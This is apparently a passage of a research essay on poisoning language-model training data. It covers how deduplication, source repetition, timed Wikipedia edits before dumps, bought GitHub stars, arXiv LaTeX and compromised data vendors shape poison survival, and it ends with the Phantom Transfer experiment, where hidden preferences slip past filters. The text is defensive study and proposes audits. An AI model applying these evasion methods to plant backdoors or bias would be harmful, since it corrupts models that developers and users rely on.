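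### Exact copies

The simplest method hashes the text of every document and keeps one document per hash. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that this reduced 786 million documents extracted from an archive of German academic websites to 111 million distinct texts. Many of the copies were presumably pages the crawler had visited more than once.

Exact copies are common in other corpora too. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues counted them in ten English corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). More than 60% of the documents in The Pile were identical to at least one other document, partly because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. The figure was about 50% for RedPajama and for the captions in LAION-2B-en.

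A builder can also deduplicate documents by URL. The original *Dolma* (2024) pipeline first kept one document per URL, which removed 53.2% of documents, and then removed 14.9% of the rest, mostly as exact copies. Deduplicating by URL also discards versions of a page whose text changed between crawls.

An attacker can evade an exact hash by changing one letter in each copy, and an address match by using different pages.

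### Near copies and MinHash

To catch copies with small changes, most pipelines list every run of $n$ consecutive words in a document. FineWeb uses runs of five. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs from two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no run in common score 0.

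Nobody can compute $s$ for every pair among billions of documents, so builders estimate it with a method called MinHash:

1. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every run in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the two documents agree only if a shared run produces it. They therefore agree with probability $s$.
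2. The program repeats this with other hash functions. FineWeb uses 112.
3. It divides the resulting numbers into $b$ bands of $r$ each. FineWeb has 14 bands of 8.
4. It treats two documents as duplicates if all $r$ numbers agree in at least one band.

All the numbers in one band agree with probability $s^r$, so the probability of a match is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With FineWeb's settings, this gives about 77% at $s = 0.75$ but only 5% at $s = 0.5$. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses the same method with 450 bands of 20 hashes, which gives 76% at 0.75 and 0.04% at 0.5. Penedo and colleagues accepted a less sharp cutoff for FineWeb because 9,000 hashes per document take far more compute and storage.

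Both pipelines then chain matches into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three form one cluster, even if A and C are too different to match directly. FineWeb keeps one document from each cluster.

The formula also shows how much an attacker's documents can have in common. Suppose all the documents are the same length, and a fraction $f$ of the runs in each comes from a shared template while the rest are unique. Any two documents then have a similarity of $f/(2-f)$. In a large batch, a document's risk of matching at least one other is higher than its risk of matching a particular one. That risk is still at most $1 - (1 - f^8)^{14}$, because a match requires all eight numbers in some band to come from the template.

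| Share of each document from the template | Similarity of two documents | Chance that two given documents match | Largest share of a batch that can match another document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 67% | 0.50 | 5% | 43% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 43% | 92% |
| 86% | 0.75 | 77% | 99% |

If an attacker keeps half the text identical across the poisoned documents, deduplication removes about one in twenty of them. A language model can easily vary the text more than that.

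A shared trigger shorter than five words adds nothing to the similarity if the words around it differ, because the documents then have no five-word run in common. A shared claim adds very little. If two 500-word pages share only one 20-word sentence, their similarity is 0.016 and they will almost never match. The backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used would probably not be removed either, since each combined ordinary text with hundreds of random tokens.

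The method works best against mass-produced pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied it to C4 in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but 3% of the documents were still near-duplicates. There were 1.8 million clusters with only two documents, but 280 had more than 5,000 and the largest had 250,933. Much of this text was machine-generated and differed only in names, places or dates.

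*Anti-AI in the Wild* tests the FineWeb pipeline on text meant for crawlers. A blogger's tarpit reused a small pool of pages, serving one of them under 13 URLs, and near-duplicate removal was the only step that rejected any of the tarpit's pages. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain vary their text, and deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 captures.

### Repeated passages and repeated meanings

An attacker can paste one poisoned paragraph into many otherwise different pages, and MinHash will not detect it. Lee and colleagues developed a tool for this case that finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one document and removes the repeats. One 61-word passage appeared 61,036 times in C4. Dolma 3's pipeline ends with a related step that targets repeated boilerplate, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its models.

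A trigger phrase is much shorter than 50 tokens. Document-level deduplication did not change the survival of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. Those comments averaged about 50 tokens, so many of them would also be too short.

Semantic deduplication looks for similar meanings instead of shared words. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, used a method called SemDeDup after a MinHash pass. A small neural network turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. SemDeDup then groups nearby embeddings, which reduces the amount of searching, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023). Within each group, it removes any document closer to another than a chosen distance. Together, MinHash and SemDeDup removed about 80% of the documents in the manufacturing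 set.

Deduplication by embedding distance could catch a false claim that an attacker has reworded 250 times, because the versions have similar meanings. But the builder would need a loose distance threshold, which would also merge honest articles about the same event. A backdoor trigger hidden in 250 articles on different subjects would hardly change their embeddings, so the method would probably miss it. *ManufactuBERT* does not test the method on poisoned text, so these predictions rest only on how it works.

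### Thinning honest text

Deduplication increases the share of poisoned documents in a pool when they are unique and much of the clean text is duplicated. In Dolma 3's web pool, exact matching removed 66% of the documents and MinHash removed 24% of the rest. A document without duplicates therefore ended up with nearly four times its original share of the pool, whether or not it was poisoned.

Penedo and colleagues demonstrated a harmful version of this while building FineWeb. They initially deduplicated all 96 snapshots against each other, starting with the newest, and lost as much as 90% of the oldest ones. They then trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that survived from a 2013 snapshot, and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded part of that snapshot, which they had deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The surviving text had more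 advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, presumably because few sites copy such material.

The experiment shows that global deduplication can concentrate junk, but it did not test poisoned documents. A larger share of the corpus should help a planted claim more than a backdoor, because the claim competes with honest text. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report that a rumour is false, deduplication can leave one copy of the report while keeping 300 rewordings of the rumour. No study cited here has measured whether this changes the claims in a model's output.

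### Which copy stays

Near-duplicates are not identical, so the builder's choice among them affects what a model learns. An attacker could copy a 1,000-word article, add 60 words of poison and publish the result. The similarity is about 0.94, and FineWeb's settings would almost certainly match it with the original. Pipelines use quite different rules to choose between the two:

| Pipeline | Copy that stays | How an altered copy could win |
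|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | A random one | By outnumbering the honest copies |
| *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*; Dolma 3 | The most recently crawled | By appearing last |
| *CCAligned* | The longest version at each URL | By adding text to the page |
| Beam | The one from the preferred source, then by quality | By reaching a preferred source or scoring well |

If deduplication keeps one copy at random from a group of $k$ altered and $h$ unaltered copies, the copy it keeps is altered with probability $k/(k+h)$. One altered copy of an article with 20 unaltered copies therefore has less than a 5% chance of being kept.

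Keeping the most recent copy of a document removes that protection. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts this rule, as does Dolma 3's near-duplicate stage. The rule keeps corrections, but if a crawler captured the brake article last year and again after somebody added a poisoned comment, the rule discards the clean version.

The rule in *CCAligned* (2019), an older collection of translated web pages, does the same. It keeps the longest text for each address, and a comment makes the page longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes ranking documents by source priority and quality. This should favour an established newspaper over a stranger's copy if the newspaper's page is in the corpus and the builder ranks it higher.

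These rules are documented, but their use in an attack is an inference. Keeping the oldest copy would defeat someone who alters a published article, since the original has to come first. It would also preserve errors that the publisher later corrected. A simpler safeguard is to record what the rule discarded. RefinedGAW links each text to the other versions from the same URL, so a builder can examine pages that gained a paragraph between crawls.

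### Pages that return in every crawl

FineWeb's builders deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately because global deduplication had given poor results. A page that stays online can therefore enter the corpus once per snapshot, up to 96 times. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a report on a model for Indian languages, cites Common Crawl's estimate that about two billion of the three billion pages in a typical snapshot had appeared in earlier ones. Its team deduplicated in batches covering one to two years because a single pass over everything would have discarded too much.

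When Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one document per URL in FineWeb, they lost 71.5% of the tokens, so the full dataset held about three and a half times as much text as one capture of each URL would. Models trained on the reduced set performed worse, and the team kept the repeated captures.

Repeats also survive when a builder splits the corpus in other ways for deduplication. Deduplicating each source separately leaves duplicates that appear in different sources (*SlimPajama-DC*, 2023). Dolma 3's builders removed exact copies across the whole corpus, but split the remaining documents into 32 shards before running MinHash. If an attacker's near-identical documents land in shards at random, one can survive in each.

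Measurements show that pages recur across crawls. This would help an attacker because quality filters usually treat the same text the same way, so a poisoned page that passes once should pass in every crawl. At roughly nine snapshots a year, 28 pages would supply 252 documents. However, Souly and colleagues did not test 28 documents repeated nine times, and a model may learn less from the repeats than from 250 different examples.

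### Counting copies as a sign of quality

Some builders remove duplicates and then use the number of copies to decide how often the model should see the one they keep. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an openly documented 65-billion-parameter model, explains that sites copy and crawlers revisit some pages more than others, so the number of copies may carry useful information about a page. The project's corpus, TxT360, therefore stores the number of duplicates for each document.

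Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, list the repetition rates that TxT360's makers chose by hand. A document with two to five copies appears three times in training, one with up to 100 copies five times, one with up to 1,000 eight times, and anything above that ten times. An attacker who published 84 different documents twice each would get 252 training examples from 168 pages.

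Penedo and colleagues criticise this scheme because they found that the most widely copied documents were generally of lower quality. For FineWeb2, their multilingual corpus, they measured how often their quality filters rejected documents from duplicate clusters of each size. The size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, every size with an above-average rate gets 1, and the rest fall in between. This method, which they call "rehydration", generally improved their models. It should also stop an attacker from increasing a document's weight by publishing thousands of copies, although a moderate number of copies might still earn it a high weight.

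*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, also gives more weight to documents from larger clusters, but caps the weight for very large clusters, which are often spam. Both projects store the weights or cluster sizes with the documents, so each developer can decide whether to repeat any documents.

The table shows the calculated rather than measured effects of these policies on 250 poisoned pages that stay unchanged through nine crawls. The calculations assume that every capture passes the filters and that TxT360's weights count repeated captures as copies.

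| Deduplication | Identical pages | Near-identical pages | Varied pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Exact hash, whole corpus | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| MinHash, whole corpus | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| Exact hash, then MinHash in 32 shards | 1 | Up to 32 | 250 |
| MinHash within each crawl | 9 | 9 | 2,250 |
| MinHash, whole corpus, then TxT360's weights | 10 | 10 | 1,250 |

The worst combination would be to keep only the newest copy in each cluster of duplicates and weight it by the cluster's size. One altered copy of an article that a thousand sites had republished could then replace the original and appear ten times in training. None of the pipelines described here is known to do both.

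### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train models on the same poison with and without deduplication. The nearest evidence comes from *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which attacks systems that look up images and text while answering a question. When the attacker used identical images for the same question, removing duplicates left one copy and made the attack much less successful. When the poisoned images came from an image generator, removing duplicates had no effect. These results match the predictions for training, but the experiment did not train a model on the poisoned data.

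A direct test would start with several crawls of the same websites. Researchers would plant exact copies, near-identical copies, reworded documents, and altered versions of widely republished articles. They would then prepare the corpus in five ways: no deduplication, exact matching, global MinHash, MinHash within each crawl, and weighting by cluster size. Testing each kind of poison under each policy with three random seeds would require 60 models, fewer than the 72 that Souly and colleagues trained. The researchers should train every model on the same number of tokens and measure the planted behaviour both before and after ordinary tuning.

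A small random sample of a large crawl would not work for this, because it would contain few duplicates. When Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurred 100 times, nearly every document in a random sample of one billion tokens appeared only once. Researchers would instead have to choose a limited set of sites and take every capture of each.

They would also need runs that always include exactly 250 poisoned documents and vary only how the honest text is deduplicated. If a planted claim influences the model more as honest copies are removed, deduplicating the honest text helps the attacker. If not, builders need to worry only about how many poisoned documents survive deduplication and how often the model sees them.

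## Repeated high-trust sources: Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv

A developer who caps the number of documents per site would have to exempt a few large sites, most likely Wikipedia, the code host GitHub, and arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review. Developers usually get this text from bulk exports or ready-made datasets, not from their own web crawl, and they may train the model on it several times. A poisoned document from one of these sites can therefore influence the model more than the same document from another site.

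### How often a model reads each document

*Olmo 3* describes how the team chose the model's training mixture. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different proportions of each source, used the results to predict how other mixtures would perform, and picked the best. This raised GitHub code from 1.5% of the available tokens to 6.9% of the training tokens. There was not enough code to fill that share, so the team trained on it about three times. They avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because the benefit of further repeats falls off quickly.

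The number of exposures to poison is the number of poisoned documents multiplied by how often the model reads each one. If it reads 63 poisoned pages four times each, it has

$$63 \times 4 = 252$$

exposures, about as many as in the runs where Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. The next table applies the same arithmetic to Dolma 3, dividing the tokens used in training by the tokens available.

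| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available | Tokens in training | Average readings | Documents for 250 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath (mathematical web pages) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 57 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 84 |
| arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 | 106 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | 302 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 | 368 |
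| Other web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 | 452 |

Olmo 3's builders did not repeat Wikipedia in pretraining. Together with Wikibooks, it supplied about 0.067% of the documents in the pool and 0.04% of the training tokens. Wikipedia's share was far larger in older training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* notes that English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of The Pile.

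Averages also hide large differences within a source. The Olmo team discarded the lowest-scoring web pages and included the best ones up to seven times, so 36 top-scoring pages could appear 252 times in total. FineMath, the most repeated source in the table, also consists of web pages, which a classifier selected for their mathematical teaching. Pages from sites without a good reputation can therefore be heavily repeated too.

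Reflection trained its Beam model for an average of 2.3 epochs on code and 2.1 on science and mathematics text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes the repetition to the need to fill out a long training run and the value of training on good text more than once. It gives no separate figures for Wikipedia or arXiv.

Nobody has shown that repeats of one poisoned document work as well as the same number of different documents. Suppose each repeat is worth a fraction $w$ of a new document. The 63 pages, with three repeats each, are then worth $63(1 + 3w)$ documents. If $w$ were below about 0.2, this would be fewer than the 100 documents used in Souly and colleagues' failed runs. It would match the number used in their successful runs only if $w$ were almost 1.

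The indirect evidence is mixed. Repeating ordinary text gives diminishing returns, which suggests that $w$ is less than 1. Repetition also makes models more likely to memorise a passage, but a model could memorise 63 pages without learning to respond to a trigger in any context. Beam's builders cut long documents at different points on each pass, which could make the repeats slightly more varied. Adding runs with 63 documents repeated four times to the original experiment would directly test the effect of repetition on the gibberish backdoor.

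A document's effect may also depend on when it appears in training. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that adding a specialised data mix late in pretraining improved many benchmark results. Olmo 3 has a similar final stage, called midtraining, in which 10% of the tokens come from selected GitHub code. The effects of poisoned data added this late may last longer, because less pretraining on clean data follows to weaken them.

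Another 3% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are questions and answers that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages. A false claim in an article could appear in several of these. A nonsense trigger would probably be lost, as most triggers were when Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned documents.

### Wikipedia and edits timed before a dump

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time has little chance of reaching a corpus. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape the live site and instead publishes dumps, which are periodic copies of all its articles. In a frontrunning attack, however, somebody edits an article just before it is copied, so the dump keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it minutes later.

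Carlini's team worked out how accurately an outsider could time such an edit. The English dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of their identification numbers at a steady rate. If the last dump started at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, a new dump that starts at $t_0$ should reach it at about

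$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the dumps' starting times. The dumps do not list when the program copied each article, but the public edit history can be used to estimate this. If a dump contains an article's 9:00 edit but not its 15:00 edit, the program copied the article between those times, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Most predictions of the copying time were within 30 minutes of the team's best estimate, which had an average uncertainty of up to about 27 minutes.

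The team also needed to know how long bad edits last. It searched the comments on 18 months of edits for phrases that editors use when they undo a change, and made no edits of its own. For each reversion it found, it measured the time since the previous edit. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

The team combined the two measurements and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English dump if an attacker made one well-timed edit to each article. The calculation counts an edit only if it comes before the earliest plausible copying time and survives until the latest one, so the real chance for a single edit could be higher. But the team chose the best timing with hindsight, and its estimate leaves out the limits on editing speed and the bans that would stop anyone from vandalising all of Wikipedia.

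At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need to edit about 3,850 articles to get 250 poisoned ones into a dump. That is fewer than the roughly 6,300 comments needed on ordinary web pages under Graf and colleagues' estimates, but all the edits would have to happen within about a day on one closely watched site. It would be much more practical to make a few targeted edits, which the attacker could repeat after each reversion. Subtle falsehoods that editors miss do not need careful timing.

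Smaller editions were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had higher estimated success rates than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small edition takes less time to copy, so its schedule is easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

### Random order, delayed release and minimum age

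Carlini's team proposed two changes to the dumps, one of which was for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a typical bad edit would be present for only about a tenth of that period. The team estimates that copying in random order would protect 89.5% of articles. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts would weaken the protection.

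The other proposal is to copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing the dump. The moderators must be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The approach works less well for articles with few regular readers and for languages with few moderators.

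A corpus builder can get a similar benefit without any help from Wikimedia by setting a minimum age for revisions. Suppose version $k$ of an article appeared at time $s_k$ and the next version replaced it at $s_{k+1}$. The builder takes the most recent version for which

$$s_{k+1} - s_k \ge T$$

and, for the current version, counts the time up to the dump. If $T$ is one day, an edit that volunteers undo within hours never qualifies, even if the attacker restores it repeatedly. On the team's figures, this would exclude about 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse.

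The rule requires the edit history as well as the ordinary dump, and it makes the corpus slightly out of date. An article about a current event may change every few minutes for days, which would leave the builder with a much older version or none. Someone could also keep a correction out of the corpus by making frequent trivial edits. A more precise rule would track how long each passage, rather than each version, has survived, but would take more computation.

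Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the attack paper came out, but the paper does not report any change to the dumps.

The Olmo team reused the March 2023 Wikipedia text from *Dolma*. It removed formatting and dropped articles of 25 words or fewer, and its report mentions no minimum age for revisions. Using an old dump doesn't replace a minimum age, because an edit made ten minutes before the text was copied is still in the dump years later. But a builder can easily check an old dump by comparing it with the current site to find passages that editors removed soon after the dump, and review those first.

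### GitHub and the price of popularity

Anyone can open a GitHub account and publish a repository, which is a project's folder of files with its full history. Other people need the owner's approval to change it. An attacker therefore has little reason to time changes to their own repository, because nobody else can undo them. GitHub can delete the repository, but any copies that a dataset builder has already made will remain.

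Builders often look for signs that other programmers value a project. The most visible sign is its number of stars, which users give to bookmark or recommend a repository. When several repositories contain the same file, the Beam team prefers the copy from the one with more stars and forks, which are users' own copies of the project. The copies are identical, so this choice cannot change the file's text, but it can attach the wrong origin to it. The team also excludes repositories with few stars when it collects software engineering examples for midtraining, so buying stars could help poisoned code get into that data.

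Vendors sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. They also searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least half the accounts within 30 days.

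The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Some had gone to popular projects that probably never asked for any, perhaps because the sellers wanted their accounts to look normal. The team therefore kept a repository only if fake stars made up more than 10% of all its stars and if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars and these were over half of that month's total. This left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars. In July 2024, the peak month, this group included 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars.

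These suspicions are statistical, and the team warns that some of the repositories may have been flagged wrongly. But 90.42% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Judging by their names, most of the deleted ones were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. The study reports no campaign aimed at training data.

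Fake stars make up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, so star counts still have some value as a signal, but an attacker can easily buy enough stars to pass a low threshold. Requiring forks as well helps only a little, because He and colleagues found a group of suspect accounts that both starred and forked, and think their operators sell both. The suspect accounts rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or wrote comments, and most of the software packages linked to these repositories had no other package depending on them. A builder could check for this kind of activity and for dependent packages instead, although a patient attacker could fake some of these signals too.

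An attacker can also exploit a repository's real popularity by breaking into an established maintainer's account. The repository's stars, age and users are all genuine, so no popularity test would detect the attack. He et al. also point to a slower route, in which someone uses fake stars to build a reputation and then asks to help maintain an important project. The best evidence in both cases is the repository's history, which shows what changed and which account changed it.

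Licence filters do not protect against this, because an attacker can attach a permissive licence. The Beam team removes files with restrictive licences for legal reasons. If anything, this increases the share of poisoned code, because it removes some legitimate projects and none of the attacker's. Content filters do not solve the problem either, since the StarCoder2 pipeline kept almost all of Poison Fountain's faulty code.

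### arXiv and moderation without peer review

arXiv is harder to write to. An author needs an account and, when new to a subject, usually an endorsement from an established researcher. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like a piece of research, but they do not verify the results. Once a paper is public, its earlier versions normally stay available even if the author corrects or withdraws it, so a builder who downloads every version also gets the discarded ones.

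In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, after a surge in submissions that it linked to generative AI. The rule makes it harder to post AI-generated surveys in bulk, but it does not apply to papers that claim new results. It also does not affect the arXiv text in Dolma 3, which ends in April 2023.

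The Olmo team uses arXiv's LaTeX files, the source code for the papers' PDFs, because LaTeX preserves mathematical notation. These files can include text that is invisible on the page, such as white words, which a moderator reading the PDF would miss. The papers average about 5,400 tokens in Dolma 3, compared with about 820 for a code file. One paper could repeat a trigger many times, although Souly and colleagues' results do not show whether that would count as one document or several.

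Publishing 106 poisoned papers would still attract attention, so arXiv seems the least practical of the three sites for a backdoor that needs hundreds of exposures. But arXiv's moderators see only a small part of the academic text in a modern corpus. In Olmo 3's mix, scientific PDFs from a wider web crawl contain about 16 times as many tokens as the arXiv papers.

### Checking a new release

Wikipedia and arXiv are easier to audit than the open web because they are much smaller and keep dated versions of everything. Dolma 3's pool has 6.7 million encyclopedia documents and 4 million arXiv papers, compared with 9.7 billion web pages. An attacker also can't take over an article by buying it, as they can with an expired domain. But the predictability of these sources helps attackers, who know in advance which pages a developer will use and sometimes when they will be copied.

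GitHub has the weakest case for special trust. Its code is among the most repeated text in both Olmo 3 and Beam, yet anyone can publish code there and no community of editors checks every file. Dolma 3 contains 167 million GitHub files, which is too many for people to read. GitHub's main advantage is its version history, which lets a builder concentrate on what has changed.

A builder can use those histories to check all three sources before each new release:

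1. **Pin a revision.** Record the exact version of every article, repository and paper, and hash the collected text. Everyone then works from the same copy, and the next release has something to be compared with.
2. **Set a minimum age.** For Wikipedia, one day removes most vandalism, and smaller editions probably need longer. For GitHub, the builder can list the repositories, wait several months and drop those that have vanished. About 84% of the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, and GitHub no longer had most of them when He and colleagues checked.
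3. **Compare with the previous dump.** A program can extract only the added text and search it for odd phrases that appear in many unrelated documents. An ordinary backdoor needs the same trigger in all its examples, and the trigger should stand out more in the additions than in the whole corpus.
4. **Review the changes with the highest weight.** Multiply the length of each addition by the number of times the model will read it, and start at the top of the list. On Olmo 3's average weights, 500 new tokens of code count for about 1,500 training tokens, while 1,000 new tokens on Wikipedia count for about 680. If a reviewer cannot tell whether a change is honest, the builder can keep the previous version of that document.

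## Accepting purchased, licensed and contractor-supplied data

Data that a developer buys seldom comes with a record of who changed it and when, which anyone can look up for a Wikipedia article or a file on GitHub. The developer knows who sold the data, but often not which people or programs produced it. Much of it goes into fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 90 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

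### Known sellers, unknown authors

| Supply | What the buyer learns from the contract | What the buyer may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed archive or feed | The owner, and its right to sell | Who wrote each item, and who edited it later |
| Data broker's collection | The broker | Who first collected the data, and what happened to it on the way |
| Labels and ratings | The labelling firm | Its subcontractors, and who was using each worker's account |
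| Expert-written tasks | The vendor and the qualifications it promises | Whether the expert did the work or asked a chatbot |
| Model-generated text | The vendor, and perhaps the model's name | The instructions the model received, and who wrote them |

A forum's owner can license its posts, but may know the authors only by user name. Someone who plants text on the forum can therefore get it into a paid dataset without dealing with the buyer. A newspaper archive carries less of this risk, because the publisher chose its writers and edited their work.

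Several companies can stand between a developer and the workers who label its data. Smith (2025) reports in Fortune that Meta hired people to review chatbot conversations through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, one of the largest labelling firms. The workers may also know little about the customer. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs* reports that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write training data, doesn't tell them whose model they are training. This makes it slightly harder for a worker to sabotage a particular developer.

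Vendors also sell reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a PowerPoint clone that comes with an expert's rubric for grading slides. For programming tasks, vendors buy other companies' code repositories, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes, so the programmers who wrote the code have no contract with the model developer. An attacker can also change the rubric so that training rewards the wrong behaviour, without adding any suspicious text.

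Vendors often sell the same environment to several developers, so a poisoned one could reach several competing models. American labs may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive environment.

### Bad work, exposed files and stolen data

In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about a programme that Scale ran to help train Google's chatbot. Experts were supposed to do the work, but as Futurism recounts, unqualified contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text. The contributors probably wanted easy pay rather than to sabotage the data. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a blog post on the affair, quotes a former contributor's claim that the programme had no authentication at first. It also quotes Scale's reply that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale's safeguards removed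 spam before anything went to customers.

Checking workers when they sign up is not enough, because other people can buy their accounts and take over the identities that the company vetted. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts with data-labelling companies. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged the trade. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar market in European accounts, including one for Outlier. The labelling companies ban resale, and Scale has barred users in some countries from its projects to curb cheating.

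Scale also managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices* relays Business Insider's review of 85 of these documents. They ran to thousands of pages and included at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects. Anyone with the link could read them and edit some of them. A stranger could have altered the instructions and caused honest workers to produce bad data.

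Mercor's breach in March 2026 began with third-party software. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from computers that ran them. These versions stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

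Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed the attack had affected it and thousands of other companies. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, and Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claim.

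The breach may have exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, as well as details of how Mercor's customers select and label their data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. By 23 April, PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) had reported at least seven class-action lawsuits, whose claims Mercor disputes. The damage to Mercor's business seems to have been limited. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), a new funding round valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach.

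None of the reports cited here describes deliberate poisoning through a data vendor. The Scale spam was poor-quality work, the open documents were a leak, and at Mercor somebody stole data but is not known to have changed any. The absence of such reports is weak evidence that vendors are safe, because a developer that found poisoned data in a delivery would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

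Theft from a vendor can also make tampering easier. A stolen database password may let an attacker change the data as well as read it, and stolen labelling instructions would help them write items that pass the customer's checks. The customer could check later deliveries against hashes from before the break-in, if the vendor had kept any where the intruder couldn't reach them.

### Poison that looks like good data

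Reading delivered data before using it catches poison only if the poison looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a fine-tuning dataset whose poison did not look suspicious. They had one model, the teacher, answer the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset. They instructed the teacher to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, but left these instructions out of the dataset. The prompts also included a request for short answers.

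The team then removed any item that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. It also had GPT-5.1-mini read every item three times, and dropped those in which the model detected any favour towards the target. The remaining items looked like ordinary short answers. In one, the teacher correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

Other models trained on this data picked up the preference. The team measured it by asking 50 variants of "Name your favourite...". Models trained on clean answers from the same teacher almost never named the target. Earlier experiments had transferred preferences through unrelated text, but mostly between models that shared a starting point. In this experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma-3, and the table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target after each defence.

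| Target | Random 10% of items removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Random removal serves as a baseline. Paraphrasing helped most, but it came close to working only against the Stalin attack. The main filters, which used word frequencies or a language model as judge, caught less than 6% of the poisoned items and flagged clean items at comparable rates. The same kinds of filter caught every item in an ordinary backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. Even a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped only one of four attacks on GPT-4.1 mini.

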